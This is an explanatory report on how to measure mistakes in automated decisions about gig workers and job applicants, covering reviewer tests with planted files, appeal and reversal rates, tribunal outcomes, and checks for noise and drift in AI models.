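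A platform could plant the files of couriers it has already proved honest, with the names changed, among the cases it sends to reviewers. Suppose it plants 20 in a month and the reviewers clear 12. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If they cleared 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. The platform should also plant the files of some proven cheats, because otherwise a reviewer who cleared everyone would get a perfect score.

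A test that plants errors in case files can also record which evidence a reviewer opens. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes such a test on an AI that checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The AI could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the researchers counted the lookups. A courier platform could count how often reviewers open the location trace or phone a customer. Planted files are less suited to testing the phone calls, because someone would have to play the customer.

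### What the override rate shows

An override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers reject the system's output, is easy to record but hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit which found that in 95% of cases police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The officers may have trusted the program too much, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

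A reversal rate near zero shows that the review changed almost no outcomes, so whatever protection workers had came from the program's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the reviewers were careless, but planted files can help settle that. Suppose reviewers reverse 2 of the platform's 400 suspensions and never clear a cheat. If they recognise 60% of the honest couriers in planted files, the two reversals suggest that the program wrongly flagged about three people, but if they recognise only 2%, the estimate rises to about 100.

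A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing a good job either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions had worse hires on average. The European professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. A regulator that required a minimum override rate would therefore encourage reviewers to disagree with the program whether or not it was wrong. A minimum score on planted files, including files of real cheats, would be harder to reach without reading the evidence.

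## Do wronged workers appeal, and do they win?

Even a reviewer who catches every mistake can help only the workers who ask for a review. Surveys and tribunal records show that some deactivated drivers get their accounts back, but not what share of wronged drivers complain, because usually nobody checks whether the platform was wrong unless the driver complains.

### What workers in Texas reported

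Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty of them, nearly a third, said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the company had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the error rate is high. The true rate could be higher than these answers suggest, because some workers who were never cleared may have broken no rules but either didn't appeal or lost. It could also be lower, if companies sometimes clear workers who did break the rules.

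The sample was small and not random. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, hired a platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others online and in places such as restaurants and airports. Of the 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 476 answered at least one question, and 127 remained after the researchers removed ineligible, fraudulent and outlying responses. Workers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, while those who had left platform work after a deactivation would have been harder to find. Even with a random sample, a result based on 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

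*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) says that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of these workers. The original report calls deactivation largely automated, but its count of 40 includes every deactivation, whether or not a person was involved.

Some workers win quickly when they have the right evidence. The delivery company Favor accused one woman of failing to complete a delivery, and she sent its support team photographs and location data showing that she had completed it. Favor reopened her account a week later, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

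Another worker never contested a mistake by Shipt, a grocery delivery company. Shipt told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60 that month. She thought the course would be less trouble than an appeal, so she took it. Shipt then closed her account for not completing the course, and reopened it only after she had taken it twice more. A count of appeals would miss the original error.

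### Australia's outside appeal

The Texas workers had to appeal to the company that had deactivated them. Australian platform workers can also go to the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that hears claims of unfair dismissal. SBS reports that protections in effect since February 2025 require platforms to notify workers of a deactivation in writing, in a language they can understand, and to let them speak to a person. Workers can bring a claim only if they have done at least six months' work on the platform.

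A government code sets out the steps a platform should follow, including a deactivation warning and a final notice (Australian Government, *Explanatory Statement*, 2024). The worker must also receive enough information about the accusation to answer it.

The draft independent review *Closing Loopholes* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2026) counts 380 applications by the end of 2025. The Commission had dismissed 63 of them by then, mostly because they fell outside its jurisdiction. By 22 April 2026, it had ordered platforms in eight cases to reopen the worker's account and restore lost pay.

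Eight orders amount to about 2% of the applications, but that isn't the workers' success rate. Most of the other applicants had settled, had withdrawn or were still waiting, and some of the settlements will have reopened an account. It's also hard to tell from the number of applications what share of wronged workers complain. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* puts the number of Uber drivers in Australia in the tens of thousands. If platforms wrongly deactivated 400 drivers in those months, nearly all of them may have applied, but if they wrongly deactivated 4,000, at least nine in ten didn't.

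For ordinary employees at the tribunal, the success rate depends heavily on which cases it includes. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*, employees made 4,841 unfair dismissal claims in those three months. During the same period, 4,030 cases ended without a ruling, while the Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. Employees won about two-thirds of the rulings on fairness, but their wins equalled less than 1% of new claims. The Commission ordered employers to give employees their jobs back in only six of the 33 cases.

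Unfair dismissal claims that ended in a judgment took 110.5 days on average. Some platform workers have waited longer. Uber Eats closed one courier's account on 29 July 2025, and he applied to the Fair Work Commission three days later. He won in 2026, more than five months after he lost access. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary of another decision, describes a driver whom Uber suspended in November 2025 and reactivated in July 2026. The Commission awarded him 10,610 Australian dollars for about eight months without access.

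Workers can wait weeks to get their accounts back even when the platform doesn't contest that the deactivation was unfair. One Uber Eats courier in this position applied to the Fair Work Commission on 30 December 2025, and the company reopened his account 52 days later, on 20 February 2026. The two sides continued to argue over his lost pay.

The Fair Work Commission expects its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years, according to its *Change at the Commission*. Since July 2026, it has been able to dismiss new deactivation claims that have no reasonable prospect of success, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms*. This could shorten the queue, but a worker without a lawyer may describe a good case so badly that it looks hopeless.

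Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, generally requires platforms to give workers 14 days' notice before closing their accounts and to offer an internal procedure for challenging the decision. Workers can therefore start a dispute while they are still earning, and a review that takes no more than two weeks could end before they lose any pay. The city's Office of Labor Standards enforces the ordinance. The notice requirement has an exception for egregious misconduct, so a driver whom a passenger accuses of assault could still lose access immediately.

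### What a win at the tribunal means

The leading Australian decision concerns Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide. Uber closed his account on 8 April 2025 after an alleged fight with passengers. According to the lawyers Motro and Setter, he said the passengers had assaulted him when he asked them to stop using drugs in his car. ACTU's *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case* (2025) reports that the Commission called the two-month deactivation "plainly unfair". His union brought the claim, which was the first to win compensation.

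The case also settled that a platform must show that the misconduct probably happened, with stronger evidence for more serious accusations. Four of the eight workers who had won by April 2026 had been accused of serious misconduct. In three of those cases, the allegations included sexual harassment and assault, and the Commission ruled for the workers because Uber hadn't produced enough evidence.

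Uber objects that the tribunal gives a customer's complaint little weight unless the customer is available for cross-examination. WESNET, a network of women's services, warns that victims of sexual assault would have to testify. In its draft, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations saw merit in Uber's argument. It asked for views on a rule that would make a deactivation fair if the platform had reasonable grounds to believe it had a valid reason.

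Such a rule would reduce successful claims even if platforms made just as many mistakes, because an innocent driver facing a false but believable complaint would lose. Under the present rule, a driver who did assault a passenger can win if the passenger won't testify. The outcome therefore depends on the standard of proof as well as on what happened in the car.

A platform can also lose because it followed a poor procedure. In May 2026 the Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver facing accusations that included dangerous driving. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that Uber had told the driver too little about the accusations and hadn't properly investigated them. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes another driver who won despite more than 15 complaints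 about safety and conduct, because Uber hadn't followed the government's code. These rulings give platforms a reason to investigate properly, but they don't establish that the drivers were innocent.

Uber wins some cases too. Fair Work Mate summarises one in which the Commission upheld the deactivation of a driver after reports of substance abuse. The driver had completed over 16,000 trips.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

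Suppose 40 of the invented platform's 100 wrongly suspended couriers appeal, twice as many as in the earlier examples, along with 30 of the 300 who cheated. The reviewers are also better than before. They reinstate 32 of the 40 honest couriers and, by mistake, 3 of the 30 cheats.

The reversal rate is then 35 out of 70, or 50%, although only 25% of the suspensions were wrong. A newspaper that confused the two would report double the true error rate. The platform could understate the error rate by counting only the 35 reversals as mistakes, which is about 9% of the 400 suspensions. Of the 100 wrongful suspensions, 68 still stand, because 60 honest couriers never appealed and 8 appealed and lost.

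The same appeal records could also come from a much better program or a much worse one.

| | Better program | Invented platform | Worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions, out of 400 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Wronged couriers who appeal | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cheats who appeal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 35 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Mistakes that stand | 8 | 68 | 168 |

A regulator that saw only the appeals couldn't tell these programs apart. It would also need to know what share of wronged couriers appeal, which is 100% in the first column, 40% in the second and 20% in the third.

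Making appeals harder can raise the reversal rate. If the platform hid its appeal form, perhaps only two cheats and the ten honest couriers with the clearest evidence would find it. If the ten won and the two lost, the reversal rate would rise to 83%, but 90 mistakes would go uncorrected.

The share of mistakes that appeals correct is the share of wronged couriers who appeal multiplied by the share of those who win. For the invented platform, that is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 40%. If 80 of the 100 wronged couriers appealed, the existing reviewers would correct 64% of the mistakes, provided the extra appeals were as easy to judge as the first 40. A platform with fairly good reviewers would therefore gain more from finding out why so few couriers appeal than from improving its reviews.

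### Why people don't appeal

A survey published by Sarah Myers West in 2018 asked 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that 230 of them appealed and 245 chose not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, or didn't expect a reply. People have more reason to fight for their income than for a deleted post, so deactivated drivers may appeal more often. But the same obstacles probably affect workers too, since more than a third of the deactivated workers in Texas couldn't work out how to appeal.

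Workers also need to know the reason for a decision in order to contest it. A third of the deactivated workers in Texas received no explanation. Houston's school district used a statistical program to evaluate teachers and dismissed some because of their scores, while the program's maker kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this secrecy prevented them from meaningfully challenging a dismissal. A lone teacher who couldn't afford a lawsuit might have had to accept the score.

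Language and the form of the appeal matter too. In the Texas survey, 27 of the 127 respondents answered in Spanish, and some of them might struggle with an appeal form in English. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry in India. Workers used the apps' chat support more than any other feature, but it worked badly for penalties and deactivations, and they wanted a human to take over within a fixed time.

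An outside tribunal has its own requirements, and a worker who doesn't meet them can lose whether or not the platform was right. The Commission dismissed one deactivation claim because the form was incomplete and the worker had neither paid the fee nor obtained a waiver, according to Fair Work Mate (2026). She also hadn't responded to several messages. HRD's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* describes a courier whose case failed because he hadn't done the required six months of regular work.

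Fear of retaliation probably deters complaints about pay or ratings more than it deters appeals against deactivation, because a driver who has already lost an account has less to lose. About half of the workers in the Texas survey feared deactivation. Researchers who had run similar surveys told Human Rights Watch that platform workers hesitated even to answer questionnaires because they feared retaliation.

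An appeal can seem pointless to workers who expect a long wait or doubt they will win. A courier who has lost €1,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance of getting it back expects to gain €50 from appealing, which is less than a day's pay. If the real chance is 80%, a courier who doesn't appeal gives up an expected €800. The platform could correct this misunderstanding at almost no cost by telling couriers how often appeals succeed and how long they take. Faster decisions would help couriers who have to find other work while they wait and may not want the old account back by the time they win.

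Rejected job applicants seldom consider whether an appeal would succeed. They may receive a standard letter or no reply, so they can't tell whether the screening program misread their CV or a better candidate applied. An employer could reject 1,000 applicants, receive no appeals and conclude that its software makes no mistakes.

### How to count the mistakes nobody contests

Platforms already have data on how many accounts they closed, how many people appealed, how many won and how long each case took, but little of this is public. In 2022 Human Rights Watch asked seven American platforms for data on their workers, pay, ratings and support systems, and none supplied it. Uber's figure of 126 European drivers deactivated for low ratings in 2021 does not show how many appealed.

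Complete appeal figures still wouldn't include the mistakes that nobody contested. The platform could estimate how many there are by reviewing a random sample of the suspensions that weren't appealed. The invented platform has 330 such suspensions a month, and 60 of them are wrong, though the platform doesn't know that. Suppose reviewers investigate 66 of them, chosen at random, and spend 45 minutes on each, including calls to the courier and customers. This takes about 50 hours and costs roughly €2,000 at €40 an hour.

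If the reviewers find that 12 of the 66 couriers were honest, the best estimate for all 330 is 60. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be between 33 and 87. After six months of sampling, the range for the monthly average would narrow to about 49 to 71. The platform should reinstate and pay the honest couriers the reviewers find, and it can use the sample to estimate roughly how many others it has missed.

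The reviewers in this example make no mistakes. Real ones do, and the platform can adjust for this if it has tested them with planted files:

e = (r − f)/(d − f)

Here r is the share of sampled couriers whom the reviewers judge honest, d is the share of honest couriers they recognise, f is the share of cheats they wrongly clear, and e is the estimated share who really are honest. If d is 80% and f is 10%, the reviewers would on average clear 15 of the 66 couriers, or about 23%. The formula then gives e as (0.227 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 18%, which is again 60 of the 330.

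The platform needs to choose the cases at random, because managers might pick easy ones and a sample of volunteers would have the same bias as the appeals. Some couriers won't answer the phone because they have found other work. The platform should report their cases separately, since assuming those couriers were guilty would hide the mistakes it is trying to count.

A sample can also reveal a common cause. If 8 of the 12 honest couriers in the sample serve tower blocks, the platform has good reason to examine its rule on long stops, even if no courier from a tower block has ever appealed.

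An employer can use the same method for job applicants. It could give recruiters 100 of the 1,000 rejected applications, mixed with some that the program accepted, and hide the program's scores. If the recruiters would have interviewed 8 of those 100 applicants and judged them correctly, the program probably rejected about 80 suitable people.

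## Can a consistency check tell drift from chance and from justified change?

An employer that rejects 1,000 applicants and receives no appeals can still run their CVs through the program again and see whether the answers change. If the answers do change, the cause could be run-to-run noise, drift, or a justified correction. With enough cases and saved records, the employer can usually separate noise from drift, but it can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change was for the better.

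The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which AI models judged job applicants. In other experiments, similar models judged start-ups, scientific papers and consumer complaints, but these judgments are only analogies for decisions about workers. None of these studies followed a system that suspends, disciplines or dismisses real people.

### Noise when nothing has changed

Ul Haq and colleagues ran four recruitment models seven times each on the same 572 CVs. Two of them, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are OpenAI language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The CVs belonged to 11 pools, one for each job. For each pool, the researchers averaged each candidate's seven scores and put the five best candidates on a reference shortlist. They then counted how many of those five were missing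 from the top five in each run.

| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (0–100) | Labels ("fit" or "not fit") that differed from the CV's usual one | Reference candidates missing from an average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With Luna, an average run replaced about one and a half of the five candidates, although nobody had changed the CVs, the job or the model. This was partly because Luna's scoring scale was coarse, so several candidates often tied for the last of the five places. This noise would seldom affect candidates far above or below the cutoff, but whether those near it got an interview would depend partly on which run the recruiter happened to use.

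An employer can reduce this noise cheaply by averaging several runs. If the errors are independent, averaging seven runs divides the variation by √7, which would reduce Luna's variation to about 1.6 points, close to Sol's. In the experiment, seven Luna runs cost about $5.50 per 1,000 CVs, compared with $9.65 for a single Sol run.

The more a program's answers vary between runs, the larger a change has to be before a check can detect it. Suppose two runs of the invented platform's unchanged program differ on 100 of 1,000 panel cases, half in each direction. An update would have to push another 22 cases toward suspension before McNemar's test raised an alarm. If the two runs differed on only 14 cases, another 10 would be enough.

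In an earlier hiring experiment, *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave fictional résumés for three jobs to 13 free versions of AI models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and repeated the exercise twice. In 13 of the 39 combinations of model and job, scores differed between rounds at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about two such results. The largest shift was a fall of 9.1 points for an underqualified candidate. Webster had to spread the work over separate sessions because of daily limits on free use, so suppliers may have changed something in between, and the experiment can't separate the effect of such changes from noise.

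Sometimes a check finds no drift. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models decide whether a complaint about a financial company deserved money, another remedy or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini repeated its earlier decision on an identical text in 97.2% of cases, and its average decision hadn't changed. JEV's answers differed from its earlier ones no more than they did when Priest scored the same text twice. A sound check should give this result for a stable model, though the two sets of decisions were at most a few weeks apart.

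### Version drift and product drift

A company that rents a model may be using a different one from the one it tested. Facchini distinguishes two ways this happens. In version drift, the supplier keeps the model but changes how it is run, for example by altering the servers, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the supplier replaces or retires the model that the name referred to. In both cases, the customer's software may keep using the same name.

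Facchini measured these changes by asking models 248,400 times whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first round of requests, in September 2025, covered models from four suppliers, and the second and third, in September and October 2026, covered models from five.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name a year later. In 2025 it offered founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua about €17,000 more than founders from less prestigious universities. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to about €13,000, and a preference for French names had disappeared. Across all nine preferences Facchini measured, chance alone would produce a change this large only about once in 200 times.

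None of the nine changes individually passed the strictest test, which treats the founders' names, rather than the answers, as independent evidence. Each round contained 5,400 answers from GPT-4.1 but only 36 names. Similarly, a platform that replayed 36 couriers' records 150 times each would learn a lot about those records but little about its other couriers.

GPT-4.1 barely changed in the five weeks between the second and third rounds, so noise is a less likely explanation for its change over the year. But the preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for elite universities grew by about a quarter in those five weeks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same preference moved about as much between the two halves of a single round as over the five weeks. Facchini repeated each round only once and so can't tell whether Claude's change was drift or unusually large noise. An employer that wants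 to know its system's normal variation should therefore replay its panel on several days, because ten runs in one afternoon may all come from the same server settings.

Product drift is easier to date. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The switch wasn't apparent from the model's answers. An audit of version 3.7 may have been accurate at the time, but customers who request that version no longer get the model it describes. This is what Facchini means by an audit expiring. However, every model favoured elite universities in every round, so an audit's finding of that general tendency could have stayed accurate for longer than its estimate of the size of any one model's preference.

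A check that follows a single figure can also mislead. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,400 more than the rest, and its successor gave them only €9,400 more. But the gap between the two groups' chances of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A courier platform that monitored only suspensions would be misled in the same way if an update suspended fewer couriers but gave the suspected ones hardly any orders.

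### When a new version keeps the old threshold

The largest changes between versions come from Guo (2026), *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, in which 20 models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated good enough to accept fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (183 papers) and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen (60 papers). When Guo reran these four models unchanged on about two dozen papers, at most five papers crossed the acceptance threshold. Telling both versions of Claude that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not close the gap between them.

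The two versions of Claude ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, although one accepted far more of them than the other. Rankings from two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so the update changed the rankings too, but much less than the verdicts.

Guo advises testing the threshold against human decisions again for every version. A platform could instead replace the fixed threshold with a rule that suspends the 2% of couriers with the highest scores. That would protect couriers from an update that raised everyone's score by five points, but it would also suspend 400 people in a month when nobody cheated. Since the total would always be 400, a control chart of monthly suspensions could never raise an alarm, even if a new version picked 400 entirely different couriers.

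### Deciding which cases are alike

Before a consistency check can compare different people, someone has to decide which differences between them matter. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), which concerns automated job interviews, separates two requirements: a system should give the same answer when only irrelevant details change, and a different answer when something important changes.

A CV's layout is a fairly clear example of an irrelevant detail. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a test for sensitivity to layout. The researchers create candidates with a known level of competence, present each in several forms, and automatically discard any version that alters the evidence. Real applicants also differ in their templates, the writing help they had, and the software that converts their files.

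Wording is less straightforward. Priest had two AI models rewrite each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the model. Yet the average differences between groups never exceeded half a percentage point, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An audit of group averages alone would therefore have missed most of the instability.

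Some of the rewrites had changed the facts. Two AI checkers flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, and often disagreed about which ones. The instability remained when Priest left out the flagged versions. Averaging over wordings helped less than averaging does against run-to-run noise. When GPT-4o-mini decided each complaint in three standard wordings and the majority decision counted, disagreement fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

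For a courier platform, the equivalent would be two honest couriers who explain the same delay in different words. Staff can decide in advance that spelling and politeness are irrelevant, but they will find it harder to agree whether a courier who missed a shift because of a flat tyre is in the same position as one who overslept.

### Consistent and wrong

Laya's score for each CV was the same in all seven runs, so it would pass any test that repeats the same input. But when Ul Haq and colleagues tested it on labelled applications, it scored a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding one line with a name or personal detail to a CV also pushed between 12% and 24% of shortlisted candidates off its shortlist. Webster calls a related problem the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a system looks fair to different groups because it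 can't tell good candidates from bad ones.

Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Italy distinguished between people but ignored a difference that the law protects. According to the court's order (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), riders booked the following week's shifts on Mondays. The 15% with the best statistics could start booking at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. One rider testified that the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, the second 13 to 17, and the last only one or two.

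The statistics measured reliability and availability at peak times. Riders' reliability fell if they failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked shift, and they could log in only from the delivery zone. The rider who testified had dropped from the second group to the third after cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice.

Suppose three riders with identical records each cancel a Saturday evening shift two hours before it starts. One is ill, one is on strike and one wants to go to a party. Deliveroo's system treats all three alike every week, so a consistency monitor would find nothing wrong. Deliveroo had acknowledged that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed shifts. The court found fault with this uniform treatment because, in its view, indirect discrimination typically consists of treating different situations in the same way.

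Three unions brought the case and won it without needing the formula behind the statistics. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the statistics, but it told riders on its own website that they could. The company never explained how it calculated the statistics, and the court held that against it because the company was in a position to prove how they worked. Deliveroo had stopped using them to control bookings on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, but the court still ruled on the old system. The employers' organisation IOE reports damages of €50,000.

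IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) blames an algorithm called Frank in its title. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics. An auditor who tested Frank for consistency could therefore have tested the wrong program.

To find this fault, a monitor would have needed the riders' reasons for missing shifts. Collecting them creates a new risk, because a company that ranks people shouldn't hold a list of who was ill or on strike. Deliveroo could have let riders mark an absence as protected without saying why, and had someone outside management check a small sample. Some riders would have abused this, but the company could have weighed that abuse against the harm of taking away most of a sick rider's working hours.

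### When the answers ought to change

A correction can look like drift. Suppose the invented platform's engineers fix the rule on long stops and then replay the panel. Forty-five couriers from tower blocks are no longer suspended, and another 20 answers change because of noise, ten in each direction. In total, 55 cases move away from suspension and 10 move toward it. McNemar's statistic is then about 31, which sets off the alarm because the successful repair moved so many cases in one direction.

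To deal with this, staff can write down which cases they expect to change, and in which direction, before they install the update, then apply the test only to the others. In this example, the remaining 20 changes are evenly split and the statistic is zero. If 15 of the 20 had moved toward suspension, the statistic would have been 5, and the engineers would have had to look for a side effect. A prediction written after the replay is much weaker evidence, because staff can make almost any result look intentional.

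The earlier decisions may themselves be the bad ones. In Guo's experiment, Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the main sample of papers good enough to accept and Opus 5.5 only 12%. Human reviewers gave such ratings in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. Someone who took the older version as the standard would conclude that the new one was far too harsh, though the older version was further from the human figure. The human reviewers aren't a firm standard either. Across the conference, the correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20.

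A company that judges every update by how little it changes will therefore keep its old mistakes. On the invented platform, an update that cleared all 100 honest couriers and still caught every cheat would reduce suspensions from 400 to 300. The control chart would raise an alarm because 300 is below its lower limit of 341. A manager who then restored the old version would suspend 100 honest people again.

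A consistency check can also miss errors that arise when conditions change and the program doesn't. If the city closes a bridge, couriers will start taking detours that the program treats as suspicious. A panel of last year's records contains no such detours, so the check will show perfect stability while honest couriers lose their accounts.

### False alarms and small groups

The more comparisons a company makes, the more false alarms it gets. About two of Webster's 13 shifts were probably due to chance, and the test can't show which ones. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 39 tests, a result would count only if chance would produce it at most about once in 780 times, instead of once in 20. But a stricter threshold also hides real changes, as the nine preferences in Facchini's study show.

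A panel makes it easier to rule out chance because staff can repeat the experiment. If noise sets off an alarm one time in 20, it will set off alarms in both of two independent replays only one time in 400. For the replays to be independent, staff have to rerun the old version as well as the new one, since an unusual set of old answers would distort both comparisons. They can't rerun live suspensions, so they have to wait for another month's figures while the couriers stay suspended.

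Small groups have the opposite problem, because real harm may never trigger an alarm. Suppose suspensions rise from 2.0% to 2.6%. A common test divides the increase by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁)/√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average and n is the number of couriers in each period. The formula treats the periods as independent. A result above about 2 is usually enough to raise an alarm.

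| | Whole platform | One depot |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers in each period | 20,000 | 400 |
| Suspensions before and after | 400 and 520 | 8 and about 10 |
| z | About 4.0 | About 0.6 |
| How often chance would produce a difference this large | About once in 16,000 times | More than half the time |

Each courier's risk has risen by the same amount in both columns. At the depot, the test would need about a year of data from before the change and a year from after it to reach a z of 2. By then, the depot would have had about 30 extra suspensions. The same problem affects any minority within a large workforce, such as couriers who use wheelchairs or work at night.

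The platform could add more of the depot's old records to its panel, because the panel can detect a change in the program with far fewer cases. If an update changes the program's answers on seven of the depot's records and all seven move toward suspension, noise alone would produce that result once in 128 times.

### Keeping hold of the version

A company should request a fixed, dated version of a model, which is called pinning, but this may not keep its answers the same. GPT-4.1's answers changed even though Facchini requested a dated version both times, and nobody can establish why because the version records from 2025 are missing. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its servers a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises that its pinned models will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover servers, safety filters or default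 settings.

Notice periods are not reliable either. OpenAI and Mistral, a French supplier, had policies of giving six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. In the two cases Facchini could check, they gave three months. The contracts did not guarantee notice for a specific model, and suppliers can edit the policies on their websites at any time.

Claude's preferences shifted while the version named in its answers stayed the same. Logging the model's version and repeating the audit after each announced change, as Facchini recommends, would miss such a shift. Only a regular replay of the panel could detect it. At the price of GPT-6 Luna in the CV experiment, replaying 1,000 records of similar length every week would cost only about $41 a year, though somebody would still have to read the results.

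A company with stricter needs can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that nobody else can change or retire it. The company then has to maintain the model itself, and a model that never changes will eventually be used in conditions that nobody tested it for.

### Panels with known answers

A panel can show whether an update made a program worse only if staff know the right answers to some of its cases. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built such a panel for hiring in *Can AI Judge You?* They wrote 210 résumés with known qualifications for 14 jobs, and asked 15 experts to check the hiring criteria and the intended ranking of the candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice could depend on which one it saw first. A company building a panel should therefore store scores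 as well as outcomes, and keep the order of the cases fixed.

Experts agree more easily on how candidates rank than on what score each should get. The three recruiters who checked Webster's résumés gave different scores but put the candidates in the same order. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used pairs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked that candidate in 96% of them. The models did worse when the two candidates were more alike.

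Cases near the threshold are the most useful for detecting change but the hardest for experts to agree on. A company can therefore keep one set of borderline records, without agreed answers, to detect change, and a second set of clear cases, with agreed answers, to check whether the program has got worse. Suppose an update turns ten right answers in the second set into wrong ones and corrects two. McNemar's statistic is then (10 − 2)²/12, or about 5.3, which is enough for an alarm. Because these cases have agreed answers, the alarm means that the program has become less accurate. For the invented platform, investigating 200 past cases for the second set would take 150 hours at 45 minutes each and cost €6,000.

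Staff can also make pairs of records that differ in one important fact and check that the answer changes. Priest did this by adding a documented bank error to some complaints. All three systems' decisions became more generous, and such changes of fact affected them at least 49 times more strongly than writing style did. The platform could take the record of a courier with long stops and add a photograph of the broken lift. If the score stays at 93, the program either can't use the evidence or gives it no weight. This test can also reveal a bad rule that has never changed.

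Successful appeals are an easy source of further cases, and the record of corrections that IPS Journal proposes could supply them. In Bologna, a few upheld complaints from riders who had been ill would have shown Deliveroo what its data left out.

Appeals are a biased sample, though, and reviewers make mistakes. Three of the 35 couriers reinstated in the earlier example had cheated, so about one in 12 of the answers taken from those cases would be wrong. The panel also needs confirmed cheats, as do the planted files that test reviewers. A random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed could supply both cheats and honest couriers.
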